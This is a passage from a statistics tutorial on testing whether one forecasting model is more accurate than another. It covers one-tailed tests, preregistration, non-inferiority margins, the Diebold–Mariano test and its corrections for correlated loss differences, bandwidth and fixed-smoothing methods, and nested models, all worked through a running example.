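If B is better by two standard errors, a one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level has 64 per cent power and a two-tailed test has 52 per cent. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* (Liang, Preacher and colleagues, 2025) combines the formulas for one-tailed and two-tailed power, so an analyst who knows the two-tailed power can find the one-tailed power without knowing δ, the true difference in standard errors.

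For 80 per cent power, δ has to be 2.49 with one tail and 2.80 with two. Since δ grows with the square root of the number of windows, the one-tailed test needs (2.49/2.80)² = 79 per cent as many windows as the two-tailed test. Lakens (2016) gives the same figure in a blog post in favour of one-tailed tests. If the true mean and standard deviation of the loss differences were those of the running example, 80 per cent power would require about 24 windows with one tail and 31 with two.

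This gain comes with a higher risk of wrongly favouring the new model, as a reader of the post pointed out. If the models are equally accurate, a one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level wrongly favours the new one 5 per cent of the time. A two-tailed test does so 2.5 per cent of the time, and wrongly favours the old one equally often. Lakens had told another reader that both tests have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, which is also true, but only half of the two-tailed test's false positives would lead anyone to adopt a new model that is no better.

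A one-tailed test at 2.5 per cent has the same 52 per cent power as a two-tailed test at 5 per cent. The extra power of a one-tailed test at 5 per cent therefore comes entirely from accepting twice as many false adoptions. That may be worthwhile if switching models is cheap and easy to reverse. If it isn't, the analyst can use one tail at 2.5 per cent, the rate that Gillibert and colleagues describe as typical for each direction.

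### When only one result would change the decision

Suppose the company will keep model A unless the test favours model B. It will keep A whether B is equally accurate or much worse, so a two-tailed test uses half of its 5 per cent significance level on a finding that would not change the decision. Gillibert and colleagues attribute a similar argument about drug trials to John Overall. A regulator that finds a drug worse than a placebo keeps it off the market, just as it would after finding no difference. Liang and colleagues give the example of a product that needs a warning label only if it is harmful, so the decision is the same whether it is harmless or beneficial.

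Expecting model B to be more accurate is a weaker reason to use one tail. Nobody can be certain beforehand that a new model is more accurate, and anyone who was certain would have no reason to test it. Liang and colleagues cite reviews of more than 2,700 published hypotheses, over 90 per cent of which predicted a direction. If a prediction were enough, nearly every test would have one tail, including those comparing forecasting models, because developers almost always predict that their own model will do better.

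The main objection to a one-tailed test is that it can never show that the model expected to win is worse, however large the difference. Rice and Gaines (1994), in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, call this an inherent dilemma and give it as one reason ecologists rarely used one-tailed tests. Hurlbert and Lombardi found such tests quite often in their own survey, summarised in *Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework* (2009). Averaged over the 1989 and 2005 volumes, more than 24 per cent of articles in *Animal Behaviour* and 13 per cent in *Oecologia* used them. Hurlbert and Lombardi concluded that none of the hundreds of tests could be justified.

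Their verdict is harsher than that of most critics. Kimmel, whom they cite approvingly, allowed one tail in 1957 if a result in the unpredicted direction would never lead to a different course of action from no difference at all. Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010), in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, set two conditions, and ask authors to publish their answers to both:

- The authors can explain why they are more interested in an effect in one direction than in the other.
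- They can explain why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction no differently from a small, non-significant one in the expected direction.

The company's decision meets both conditions. A researcher's test of their own new forecasting method usually does not meet the second, because if the method did much worse, the researcher would look for a bug or warn others against using it. A comparison of two published models with no incumbent does not meet the first.

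Hurlbert and Lombardi's case is also weaker for choosing a model to adopt than for ecology. They think a test should summarise evidence, and they object to fixed significance levels because scientists rarely act on a single result. But they accept fixed levels in industrial quality control, where people use the p-value to choose between two actions. Choosing which model to run next month seems closer to quality control than to a study of animal behaviour.

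Cox (1982), in *Statistical Significance Tests*, recommends two tails for routine use because a substantial effect in an unexpected direction can rarely be dismissed and can often be explained afterwards. Cox also considers the choice largely a matter of convention, since a two-tailed p-value of 0.1 with the effect in the expected direction conveys the same information as a one-tailed 0.05. This is true for a reader who knows which test was used, but the choice can still change the decision of a company committed to a 5 per cent rule.

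An analyst who mainly wants to detect an improvement but would also act on a bad loss can divide the 5 per cent unequally. Leventhal (1999), in *Updating the Debate on One- versus Two-Tailed Tests*, argues for a test of this kind, and Lakens (2016) suggests it in a follow-up post. The power, calculated as above, is:

| Level for "B is better" | Level for "A is better" | Power if B is better by 2 standard errors | Power if A is better by 2 standard errors |
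|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| 4% | 1% | 60% | 37% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 52% | 52% |

The test in the second row gives up little power and still has a fair chance of detecting a real loss. In the running example, though, it would have changed the result, because the p-value of 0.048 is above 0.04.

### Choosing the direction afterwards

Suppose an analyst sees which model has the lower MAE and then runs a one-tailed test in that model's favour. If the models are equally accurate, t is above 1.80 in 5 per cent of cases and below −1.80 in another 5 per cent. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis in both cases, so the false-positive rate is 10 per cent. The p-value from such a test is always half the correct two-tailed value, so it can never be above 0.5.

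Switching to one tail only when it helps the new model, B, raises the false positive rate less than switching whichever model is ahead. An analyst might plan a two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level and change to one tail if B is ahead but not quite significant. If the models are equally accurate, the test then wrongly favours B 5 per cent of the time and A 2.5 per cent, a total of 7.5 per cent.

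Hurlbert and Lombardi describe the temptation for a researcher with a two-tailed p-value of 0.08 to "quietly make a post hoc 'prediction'" and report 0.04. In *Publication Bias* (2021), a survey of researchers who run experiments in software engineering, 21 per cent said that they had changed a two-tailed test into a one-tailed one. Some may have had good reasons, but *The Search for Significance*, a 2015 study of p-values in psychology, notes that readers cannot check whether the choice came before the data. One-tailed p-values between 0.025 and 0.05, such as the 0.048 in the running example, attract suspicion because they would not be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-tailed test.

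For this reason, Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, defends one-tailed tests only for researchers who have clearly preregistered them, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. Lakens predicted in 2016 that preregistration would finally allow researchers to take advantage of one-tailed tests, but there is little sign of this so far. In *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, software detected one-tailed tests in 5 per cent of articles published up to 2015 and 3 per cent of later ones, but it found no stated direction in 86 per cent of articles, so the true shares are uncertain.

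An analyst with no direction in mind can choose one using part of the data and test it on the rest. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (2026), a paper on predicting who benefits from a treatment, does this for each direction it tests. In the running example, B has a mean advantage of 2.17 units in the first six windows, so the analyst would test whether B is better in the last six. B's mean advantage there is −0.17 units, and the one-tailed p-value is about 0.58. The method keeps the false-positive rate at 5 per cent but leaves only six windows for the test, so it is better suited to long records.

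### Running both one-tailed tests

Electricity price forecasters often run a one-tailed test in each direction at the 5 per cent level and report both. One of the two tests rejects the null hypothesis whenever a two-tailed test at the 10 per cent level would.

Statisticians disagree about whether running a one-tailed test in each direction requires a correction. AFNI's *Sidenote on sidedness*, a handout for users of a brain imaging program, warns that an uncorrected pair of tests "necessarily" inflates the false-positive rate. Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, agrees if the analyst will report a difference when either test is significant. But Rubin sees no need for a correction if the analyst makes a separate decision about each direction, because each decision depends on only one test.

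Rubin's reasoning is valid for each claim taken separately. If B is no better than A, the analyst has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly saying that B is better, whatever the other test shows. But few people report a comparison that way. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values*, a 2021 paper, observes that nobody who gets a significant two-tailed result concludes that there is an effect of unknown direction. Analysts name the winner, which in practice makes a two-tailed test at 5 per cent a pair of one-tailed tests at 2.5 per cent each. Someone who runs both one-tailed tests at 5 per cent and names the winner will wrongly name a winner in 10 per cent of comparisons between equally good models. A company with an incumbent model cares only about wrongly naming the challenger, but a researcher ranking two models cares about errors in both directions and should halve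 the level of each test to 2.5 per cent.

### A p-value close to 1

If the two models' errors in the running example were swapped, the one-tailed p-value would be 0.952, which is 1 minus half the two-tailed value. (For tests based on counts, such as the sign test, that rule is only approximate, because the observed count belongs to both tails.)

With a p-value of 0.952, the company should keep model A, and the analyst can report that B's average error was higher in these windows. But the analyst can't call A significantly better, because the planned test could only show that B was better. *Failing the Future* reports three attempts to replicate a psychologist's evidence for precognition. The replications used one-tailed tests, like the original study, and the paper notes that this choice ruled out in advance any significant result in the opposite direction, "no matter how extreme".

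Hurlbert and Lombardi say that a high one-tailed p-value should only lead the analyst to suspend judgement. This is good advice for a p-value of 0.4 but less so for one of 0.9999, when the two-tailed value would be 0.0002. Lakens would let the analyst describe such a result but not test it, since the hypothesis came from the data. This seems too strict when only the direction was left open, because doubling the smaller one-tailed p-value already allows for a choice between two directions. The analyst could report the 0.0002, say that the comparison was unplanned, and check the result on new windows.

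### Testing that the new model is not much worse

Sometimes a new model is attractive for other reasons, such as being cheaper to run, and only needs to be nearly as accurate as the old one. A non-significant difference does not establish that, but a non-inferiority test can. The analyst chooses a margin m, the largest increase in average loss that would be acceptable, and tests these hypotheses:

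null: μ ≤ −m

alternative: μ > −m

t = (d̄ + m) / (s/√n)

This is still a one-tailed test, but rejecting the null now means that the new model is not worse by m or more.

Suppose a cheaper model C has the same MAE as A over the twelve windows, and the standard error of the mean difference is again 0.55. Each unit of error costs the company £1, and C saves 50p per window in running costs, so the company breaks even if C's MAE is 0.5 units higher. A one-tailed test of whether C's MAE is higher by less than this margin gives t = 0.5/0.55 = 0.91 and p of about 0.19. Even with equal MAEs, twelve windows are too few to rule out extra error that would cancel the saving. If C saved £1 per window, the margin would be 1.0, t would be 1.82 and p would be 0.048.

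The analyst must therefore set the margin from costs before anyone sees the errors. Otherwise, the analyst could always choose one large enough for C to pass, which here means any margin above 0.99.

A margin can also be a percentage. To test whether a new model's MAE or RMSE is less than 10 per cent higher than A's, the analyst multiplies A's errors by 1.1 before calculating the losses, then runs the usual one-tailed test against zero. With a percentage margin, the analyst doesn't have to state a margin for squared error in squared units.

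With a negative m, the same formula tests whether the improvement exceeds a required minimum. If adopting model B cost 50p per window, the company should require an improvement of more than 0.5 units. B's t would then fall from 1.82 to 0.91, and its p-value would rise to 0.19.

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) describe three-sided testing, which sets a margin on each side of zero and tests whether the difference is below both margins, between them or above both. It suits an analyst who would act differently in each case. There may be too little data to support any of the three conclusions, as there would be for model C with margins of 0.5.

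### What to write down before the outcomes are known

The plan should fix everything that could change the p-value, and state what will happen if the new model loses:

- which model is established and which is new
- the loss, the forecast windows and what counts as one observation
- the test, the significance level and the number of tails
- the reason for using one tail, including what the analyst would do if the new model were much worse
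- any margin, with the costs behind it
- what the analyst will report if the difference goes the other way

For the running example, it could read: "The company will keep model A unless a one-tailed paired t-test on absolute errors in windows 1 to 12 favours model B at the 5 per cent level. If B does worse by any amount, the company will keep A, just as it would if there were no difference. If B has the higher MAE, the report will give both MAEs and the two-tailed p-value, and will describe the result as unplanned."

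A dated plan is less convincing in forecasting than in a laboratory experiment because most comparisons use outcomes that already exist, and the analyst may have run both models on them before writing the plan. Registering the plan before the target periods begin removes that doubt, but twelve monthly windows would then take a year. A quicker option is for a colleague to hold back the most recent outcomes until the analyst has submitted the plan and both sets of forecasts. This works only if the analyst can't look up the outcomes elsewhere.

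## Correcting for overlapping and correlated windows

The p-value of 0.048 in the running example is valid only if the loss differences are independent across windows, and it is too low if neighbouring differences tend to be alike. If models A and B forecast two periods ahead and the origin moves forward one period at a time, each forecast overlaps with the next.

### Why loss differences are correlated

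The error of a forecast made in period 100 for period 102 includes the surprises in periods 101 and 102. The error of the next forecast, made in period 101 for period 103, includes those in periods 102 and 103, so both errors include the surprise in period 102. For a random walk, the error of the best two-step forecast is the sum of two surprises, so neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and errors further apart are uncorrelated. In general, the errors of the best possible h-step forecasts under squared error can be correlated only if they are at most h − 1 periods apart.

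Subtracting one model's loss from the other's removes only part of this correlation. Under squared error, the loss difference is a product:

(A's error)² − (B's error)² = (B's forecast − A's forecast) × (A's error + B's error)

If B's forecasts are usually a little higher than A's, a run of unexpectedly high outcomes gives B a run of wins.

Overlapping estimation windows have a similar effect, even for one-step forecasts. A model that forecasts the average of the last 75 observations replaces only one of the 75 at each new origin. If the average is too high now, it will probably stay too high for many periods. Faults in a model, such as a poorly estimated level, can also persist from one window to the next.

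### The variance of a correlated average

Let γ₀ be the variance of the loss differences and γⱼ the covariance between differences j windows apart, known as the autocovariance at lag j. The variance of the mean of n differences is the sum of the covariances of all n² pairs, divided by n². Of these pairs, n match a difference with itself and 2(n − j) match differences j windows apart, so

variance of d̄ = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(1 − 1/n)γ₁ + 2(1 − 2/n)γ₂ + …]

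In a long record, the factors (1 − 1/n), (1 − 2/n) and so on approach 1 for the lags that matter. The expression in square brackets then becomes the long-run variance:

ω² = γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …

This derivation assumes that the mean and the autocovariances stay the same throughout the record.

The ordinary t-test uses γ₀ where it should use ω². If the correlation between neighbouring differences is 0.35 and longer lags have none, ω² is 1.7γ₀. In a long record, a one-tailed t-test at the 5 per cent level would then wrongly favour the new model about 10 per cent of the time. If the correlation instead fades gradually with lag, as ρ, ρ², ρ³, …, ω² is γ₀(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which equals 3γ₀ for ρ = 0.5 and 19γ₀ for ρ = 0.9.

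### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

The Diebold–Mariano statistic divides the mean loss difference by a standard error based on an estimate of the long-run variance:

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/n)

The analyst estimates each γⱼ by multiplying pairs of deviations from the mean that are j windows apart, summing the products and dividing by n. The estimate of ω² cannot use all n − 1 lags, because deviations from a sample mean add up to zero and the result would always be zero. Diebold and Mariano's original test stops at lag h − 1, because the correlation should be zero at longer lags if the forecasts are the best possible, and it uses critical values from the normal distribution.

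For the absolute errors in the running example, the calculation has four steps:

1. The mean difference is 1, and the twelve deviations from it are 1, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, −2, −2, 0 and −4.
2. Their squares add up to 40, so the estimate of γ₀ is 40/12 = 3.33.
3. The products of neighbouring deviations add up to 14, so the estimate of γ₁ is 14/12 = 1.17. The lag-one autocorrelation is 14/40 = 0.35.
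4. With h = 2, ω̂² = 3.33 + 2 × 1.17 = 5.67, and DM = 1/√(5.67/12) = 1.46.

The normal distribution gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.073, which is still too low for such a short record.

### The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction

The estimate of the long-run variance tends to be too small, because the analyst measures deviations from the sample mean, which always lies in the middle of the sample. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction for this bias:

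corrected DM = DM × √{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

They also replaced the normal distribution with the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

When the loss differences are uncorrelated, the estimate of γ₀ averages (n − 1)/n times the true variance, and the estimate of each γⱼ, which should be zero, averages −(n − j)/n² times the true variance. Adding the first of these averages to twice the sum of the others, for j = 1 to h − 1, gives the true variance times exactly the fraction under the root in the correction factor. For n = 12 and h = 2, that fraction is 0.764, so the estimated long-run variance is 24 per cent too low on average. The correction is only approximate when the differences are correlated.

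At h = 1, the fraction is (n − 1)/n. The original statistic divides the sum of squares by n, whereas the paired t-test divides it by n − 1. The correction factor cancels this difference. In the running example, the original statistic is 1.90, and 1.90 × √(11/12) = 1.82, which is the value of t in the paired test. The corrected test and the paired test both use 11 degrees of freedom, so their p-values are also identical.

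At h = 2, the corrected statistic is 1.46 × √0.764 = 1.27 and the one-tailed p-value is about 0.12, so Model B's apparent advantage is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. For squared error, the p-value rises from 0.27 to 0.32.

The estimated autocorrelation of 0.35 is very uncertain. With twelve independent differences, chance would often produce values between −0.3 and 0.3. A significance test on the autocorrelation is therefore a poor way to decide whether to correct. The forecast horizon is a better guide because it is known in advance, and consecutive two-step forecasts share a surprise regardless of the estimated autocorrelation.

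Software can't work out the horizon from a list of errors. Aptech's *dmTest*, a function for the statistical program GAUSS, assumes h = 1 by default and then includes no lags, so an analyst who forgets to change the setting gets an uncorrected standard error. The function also returns a one-tailed p-value for the claim that the first model is better, so the new model has to be entered first.

### Negative variance estimates

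Negative autocovariances can make the estimate of ω² negative, and the test statistic then can't be computed because it requires the square root of that estimate. For example, four two-step loss differences of 3, −1, 3 and −1 have a mean of 1 and deviations of 2, −2, 2 and −2. This gives γ̂₀ = 4 and γ̂₁ = −3, so ω̂² = 4 + 2(−3) = −2.

Diebold and Mariano expected negative variance estimates to be rare, but Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that they are common when there are few forecasts and the horizon is long. In their simulations of six-step forecasts, the estimate was negative about 20 per cent of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40 per cent with eight. When they imitated a published study of euro-area inflation that had 21 forecasts made 12 quarters ahead, about a third of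 the estimates were negative.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite. A two-tailed test then always rejects the null, and a one-tailed test rejects it whenever the new model has the lower average loss. Harvey and colleagues found that a two-tailed test with this rule, run at the 10 per cent level, rejected a true null almost half the time in the worst cases. It is safer to treat a negative estimate as a failure to measure the variance and not reject the null. With that rule, the false-rejection rate was at most about 16 per cent, although the test had less power.

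### Bandwidth

Newey and West's estimator avoids the problem by giving distant lags less weight. It uses Bartlett weights, which decline in a straight line to zero and guarantee that the estimate is never negative. The analyst has to choose the bandwidth M, which sets how quickly they decline:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(1 − 1/M)γ̂₁ + 2(1 − 2/M)γ̂₂ + …, up to lag M − 1

Authors and programs define the bandwidth differently. A bandwidth of 1 includes no lags in the formula above but gives half weight to the first lag in Harvey and colleagues' version. For the running example, half weight reduces ω̂² from 5.67 to 4.50 and raises the statistic to 1.63. The one-tailed p-value from the t distribution is then 0.065, compared with 0.12 for the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold version. An analyst who reports "Newey–West standard errors" should therefore state the number of lags included.

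Some researchers combine Newey and West's Bartlett weights with the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold factor, as does Aptech's function. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, does this with 204 to 208 observations. Harvey and colleagues point out that the factor does not apply to Bartlett weights, because it corrects the bias of a different estimator. The mismatch probably does little harm with about 200 observations, where the factor is 0.94 even for 12-step forecasts, but it matters more with a dozen windows.

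A narrow bandwidth makes the standard error too small because it leaves out some of the correlation, while a wide one makes it erratic because it includes many poorly estimated autocovariances. A common textbook rule sets the bandwidth at 0.75 × n^(1/3), which gives 5 for 200 observations. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, used this rule with normal critical values to test the mean of a series whose correlation faded as 0.7, 0.7² and so on. The test rejected a true null 14 per cent of the time instead of 5. At the other extreme, a bandwidth equal to the whole sample reduced power by up to 23 percentage points compared with a test that used the true variance.

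Lazarus and colleagues recommend a bandwidth of 1.3 × √n, or 19 for 200 observations. They derived it by minimising a weighted sum of the squared size distortion and the squared power loss, with 90 per cent of the weight on size. The rule therefore depends on their judgement that size distortion is worse than power loss. They designed it for correlation no stronger than in that example.

### Fixed-smoothing critical values

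A test with a wide bandwidth needs higher critical values than the normal distribution gives. The normal distribution would be right if the estimate of ω² were exact, and the usual theory justifies it by assuming that the bandwidth becomes a negligible fraction of the sample as the sample grows. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) instead kept the bandwidth at a fixed fraction of the sample, b = M/n. The estimate then stays noisy however large the sample is, and the critical values account for that noise. This approach is called fixed-b inference and is one form of fixed-smoothing inference.

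For Bartlett weights, Kiefer and Vogelsang's approximation to the one-tailed 5 per cent critical value is

1.6449 + 2.1859b + 0.3142b² − 0.3427b³

At b = 0, the critical value is the normal value of 1.645. For the running example, 1.3 × √12 rounds up to a bandwidth of 5, so b = 0.42 and the critical value is 2.59. The statistic of 1.30 is below this value, so the test does not reject.

Two other fixed-smoothing methods use ordinary t tables. Both focus on the slowest movements in a series because the long-run variance depends on them. The equal-weighted cosine method measures how closely the loss differences follow each of B slow cosine waves, averages the squared results, and uses the t distribution with B degrees of freedom. Lazarus and colleagues recommend setting B to 0.4 × n^(2/3), rounded down. The weighted periodogram method, which Coroneo and Iacone brought to forecast comparison,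 uses m pairs of sine and cosine waves and has 2m degrees of freedom.

Harvey and colleagues found that the periodogram method had the most reliable false-rejection rate for forecasts more than one step ahead. At a nominal level of 10 per cent, the rate was generally below 12 per cent, except with eight forecasts and strong correlation. For one-step forecasts, where their simulated errors were independent, the method was unnecessary and could reduce power by 15 percentage points or more. They recommend the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold test for one-step forecasts.

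### Averaging blocks of windows

A simpler approach is to divide the record into consecutive blocks, average the loss differences in each and run a t-test on the averages. If the blocks are much longer than the correlation lasts, their averages are nearly independent. In the running example, four blocks of three windows have averages of 2.67, 1.67, 0.67 and −1.00, which give t = 1.28 with three degrees of freedom and a one-tailed p-value of about 0.15. The averages fall steadily, which suggests that three windows are too few to make the blocks independent, or that B's advantage is fading.

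Using only every second window would also remove the overlap between two-step forecasts. But windows 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 give a one-tailed p-value of 0.04, while windows 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 give 0.30. An analyst who looks at both halves can choose the one with the result they prefer. The method also discards half the data, so blocks are usually better.

### How often each test rejects a true null

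Shin and Schor (2026) compared these methods on simulated data in *ForeComp*. They followed an earlier design in which one forecast is always zero and the other is the average of the last R observations. The zero forecast is biased because the series has a mean slightly different from zero, and the average is noisy because it uses only R observations. They set the mean so that the two forecasts have the same expected squared error, which makes the null hypothesis true.

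They used four values of R from 25 to 175, horizons of 1, 3 and 12, and records of 25 to 1,000 forecasts, with 5,000 simulated records for each combination. In the first of two designs, loss differences are correlated up to R − 1 periods apart, well beyond the h − 1 lags in the original test. With 75 forecasts, two-tailed tests at the 5 per cent level rejected this often, averaged over the four values of R:

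| Method | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett, narrow bandwidth, normal critical values | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Bartlett, wide bandwidth, normal critical values | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Bartlett, wide bandwidth, fixed-b critical values | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Equal-weighted cosine | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
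| Five blocks | 5.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction is sufficient at short horizons, but at h = 12 it still rejects a true null more than twice as often as it should. The two wide-bandwidth tests use the same statistic, so the drop in the rejection rate from 11.8 to 5.2 per cent is due entirely to their different critical values.

In the second design, the correlation stops at h − 1 lags, as the original test assumes, but the test still rejects 15.5 per cent of the time at h = 12. The main problem at this horizon therefore seems to be that 11 autocovariances are hard to estimate from 75 forecasts, not that the test leaves out correlation at longer lags. With 25 forecasts in the first design, the original test rejects about 35 per cent of the time at h = 12 and the fixed-b test about 8 per cent, so fixed-b critical values do not fully solve the problem in very short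 records.

If the original test's 16 per cent of false rejections split evenly between the two directions, a one-tailed test at 2.5 per cent would wrongly favour the new model 8 per cent of the time. The split may be uneven because differences in squared error can be skewed.

Shin and Schor conclude that controlling false rejections better reduces power only slightly. They compared power after adjusting every test to reject a true null exactly 5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, the fixed-b test detected a real difference 81 per cent of the time and the original test 75 per cent. With 75 forecasts, no method detected one more than 13 per cent of the time, so those results provide little evidence about which is more powerful.

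### Nowcasts of US output growth

The choice of method can change the result on real data. Shin and Schor compared two forecasts of US output growth over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. One was the consensus nowcast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which forecasts the quarter already under way, and the other was a no-change forecast. The loss difference is the no-change forecast's squared error minus the survey's, so positive values favour the survey.

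Their tests were two-tailed. The one-tailed results below are new calculations from their statistics. They use t critical values, except for the fixed-b test, which uses Kiefer and Vogelsang's formula with b = 9/40. All tests are at the 5 per cent level.

| Method | Statistic | Two-tailed critical value | Rejects? | One-tailed critical value | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes | 1.64 | Yes |
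| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes | 1.68 | Yes |
| Bartlett, bandwidth 4, normal | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes | 1.64 | Yes |
| Bartlett, bandwidth 9, fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | No | 2.15 | Yes |
| Equal-weighted cosine, 4 waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | No | 2.13 | No |
| Weighted periodogram, 3 pairs | 1.98 | 2.45 | No | 1.94 | Yes |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No | 2.13 | Yes |

In the two-tailed tests, all three standard methods reject equal accuracy, but none of the four fixed-smoothing or block methods do. Shin and Schor suspect that the standard tests reject too easily, and recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results when the two groups disagree. In the one-tailed tests, three of these four methods also reject, two of them by a margin of 0.04 or less. The cosine method still does not reject, with a p-value of 0.07.

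Shin and Schor's replication of Coroneo and Iacone's earlier results is a partial check on these calculations. It marks the periodogram statistic of 1.98, and a fixed-b statistic of 2.19 with a bandwidth of 6, as significant at the 10 per cent level in a two-tailed test. For positive statistics, this is equivalent to the 5 per cent level in a one-tailed test.

The one-tailed results add no new evidence for the survey, because the direction of the difference was already known when they were calculated. The longer record of 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016 is more informative. Its periodogram statistic is 5.21, far above every critical value in the table. The survey's nowcasts were very probably better than the no-change forecast, and the two-tailed tests for 2007 to 2016 probably failed to reject the null hypothesis because the short record gave them low power.

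The methods can still disagree when the test is one-tailed. For forecasts four quarters ahead in 1997 to 2006, the original statistic is 1.84, which is significant. The fixed-b and periodogram statistics, 1.87 and 1.68, are not significant because they fall below their critical values of 1.98 and 1.94.

The result also depends on the bandwidth. With fixed-b critical values, the two-tailed test of the nowcast comparison rejects the null at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 but at no wider bandwidth. ForeComp can plot the result at each bandwidth, together with the estimated size distortion and loss of power. The plot is useful for checking how fragile a result is, but an analyst could also use it to find a bandwidth that rejects the null, so the test plan should also specify the bandwidth rule.

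### When the correlation is very strong

Even fixed-smoothing methods fail if the loss differences change slowly compared with the length of the record. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated loss differences containing a component whose persistence, φ, ranged from 0 to 0.99. With 50 forecasts, a bandwidth of 7 and fixed-b critical values, their two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level rejected this often:

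| φ | Equal expected squared error | Expected squared errors differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.9 | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| 0.99 | 71.0% | 70.6% |

Power almost disappears as φ rises to 0.75. At 0.9, the test rejects more often when the forecasts are equally accurate than when one is better, and at 0.99 it rejects about 70 per cent of the time in either case. Power falls partly because of the correlation and partly because the simulated loss differences become more variable. Their standard deviation is about twice as high at φ = 0.75 as at zero, so the same average advantage is harder to detect. Lengthening the record to 100 forecasts lowers the false-rejection rate at φ = 0.9 from 22.9 to 18.0 per cent.

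Such strong correlation can arise when the established forecast is very simple. Coroneo and Iacone compared a small statistical model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 per cent over 44 quarters. Inflation stayed below 2 per cent for long periods, so the constant forecast was too high for years. For forecasts two quarters ahead, the model's mean squared error was 0.35, against 1.42 for the constant. But neighbouring loss differences had a correlation of 0.83, and the periodogram test with two pairs of waves gave a statistic of 1.91. This is not significant at the 5 per cent level even in a one-tailed test, where the critical value is 2.13.

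The test can therefore be less likely to show that a good model beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a nearly equal competitor, which Coroneo and Iacone call a "perverse and undesirable feature". A company could then keep a bad forecast because the forecast's errors are so persistent.

In longer records, false rejections can be the bigger danger. Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, studied series with long memory, meaning that their correlation fades so slowly that the autocovariances have no finite sum. Loss differences can inherit long memory from the outcomes and the forecasts, especially when the forecasts are biased. They proved that the usual Diebold–Mariano test then rejects a true null with a probability that approaches 100 per cent as the record grows. In their application to stock-market volatility, adding a measure of expected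 volatility from option prices seemed to improve forecasts significantly, but most of these improvements were no longer significant under tests that allow for long memory.

Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking the loss differences for strong dependence before running the test. One check is a unit-root test, whose null hypothesis is that shocks to the series never fade. Failure to reject that null suggests strong dependence but doesn't prove it, because unit-root tests also have low power in short records. With only twelve windows, this check would be almost useless, and the analyst would have to use the forecast horizon and the way the two models work to judge whether their errors are likely to persist.

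## When the forecasts come from fitted or nested models

The tests so far use only the two models' errors, so the arithmetic is the same whether a forecast came from a regression or a committee. But if an analyst has fitted both models to data, "B is better than A" can mean any of these:

- The forecasts that B issued have a lower expected loss than A's.
- B's forecasting method, including how the analyst estimates its coefficients and from how much data, has a lower expected loss than A's.
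- B's model would have a lower expected loss if both models had their true coefficients, the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data.

A better model can be a worse forecasting method when its parameters have to be estimated. Suppose a series varies independently around a mean of 0.1 with a variance of 1. As in Shin and Schor's simulations, one model always forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average of the last m observations. The first has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. The second would have an expected squared error of 1 if it used the true mean, so it is the better model. With an estimated mean, its expected squared error is 1 + 1/m, which is 1.04 for an estimation window of 25 observations. It is the better method only when the window is longer than 100 observations.

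### Comparing forecasts or comparing models

Diebold insists that the Diebold–Mariano test is for comparing forecasts. The test takes the forecast errors as given and requires no assumptions about the models that produced them. Many researchers use it instead to choose between fitted models. Diebold objects that holding back part of the record for the test wastes data, because model comparisons that use the whole record have more statistical power.

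For two nested linear models with normal errors, Diebold recommends the F-test, which compares their sums of squared residuals over the full sample. For larger sets of models, the Akaike and Schwarz information criteria (AIC and SIC) raise each model's average squared residual to offset the flattering effect of fitting. With k coefficients and T observations, they are equivalent to:

AIC: average squared residual × e^(2k/T)

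SIC: average squared residual × T^(k/T)

The analyst picks the model with the lowest AIC or SIC. With 100 observations, an extra coefficient has to cut the average squared residual by 2.0 per cent to lower the AIC and by 4.5 per cent to lower the SIC.

In *Comment*, a 2015 reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann defend testing on later periods as protection against data mining (trying many models and reporting the best). They simulated 50 observations and a pool of worthless predictors, then looked for the best model with four predictors. They counted a success when that model beat the true model's sum of squares by 9.49, which a single four-predictor model does 5 per cent of the time on the data used to fit it. With 25 predictors to choose from, the success rate on the fitted data was above 70 per cent. On new data, the rate reached 5 per cent only when the pool had 20 predictors, which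 gives 4,845 possible models.

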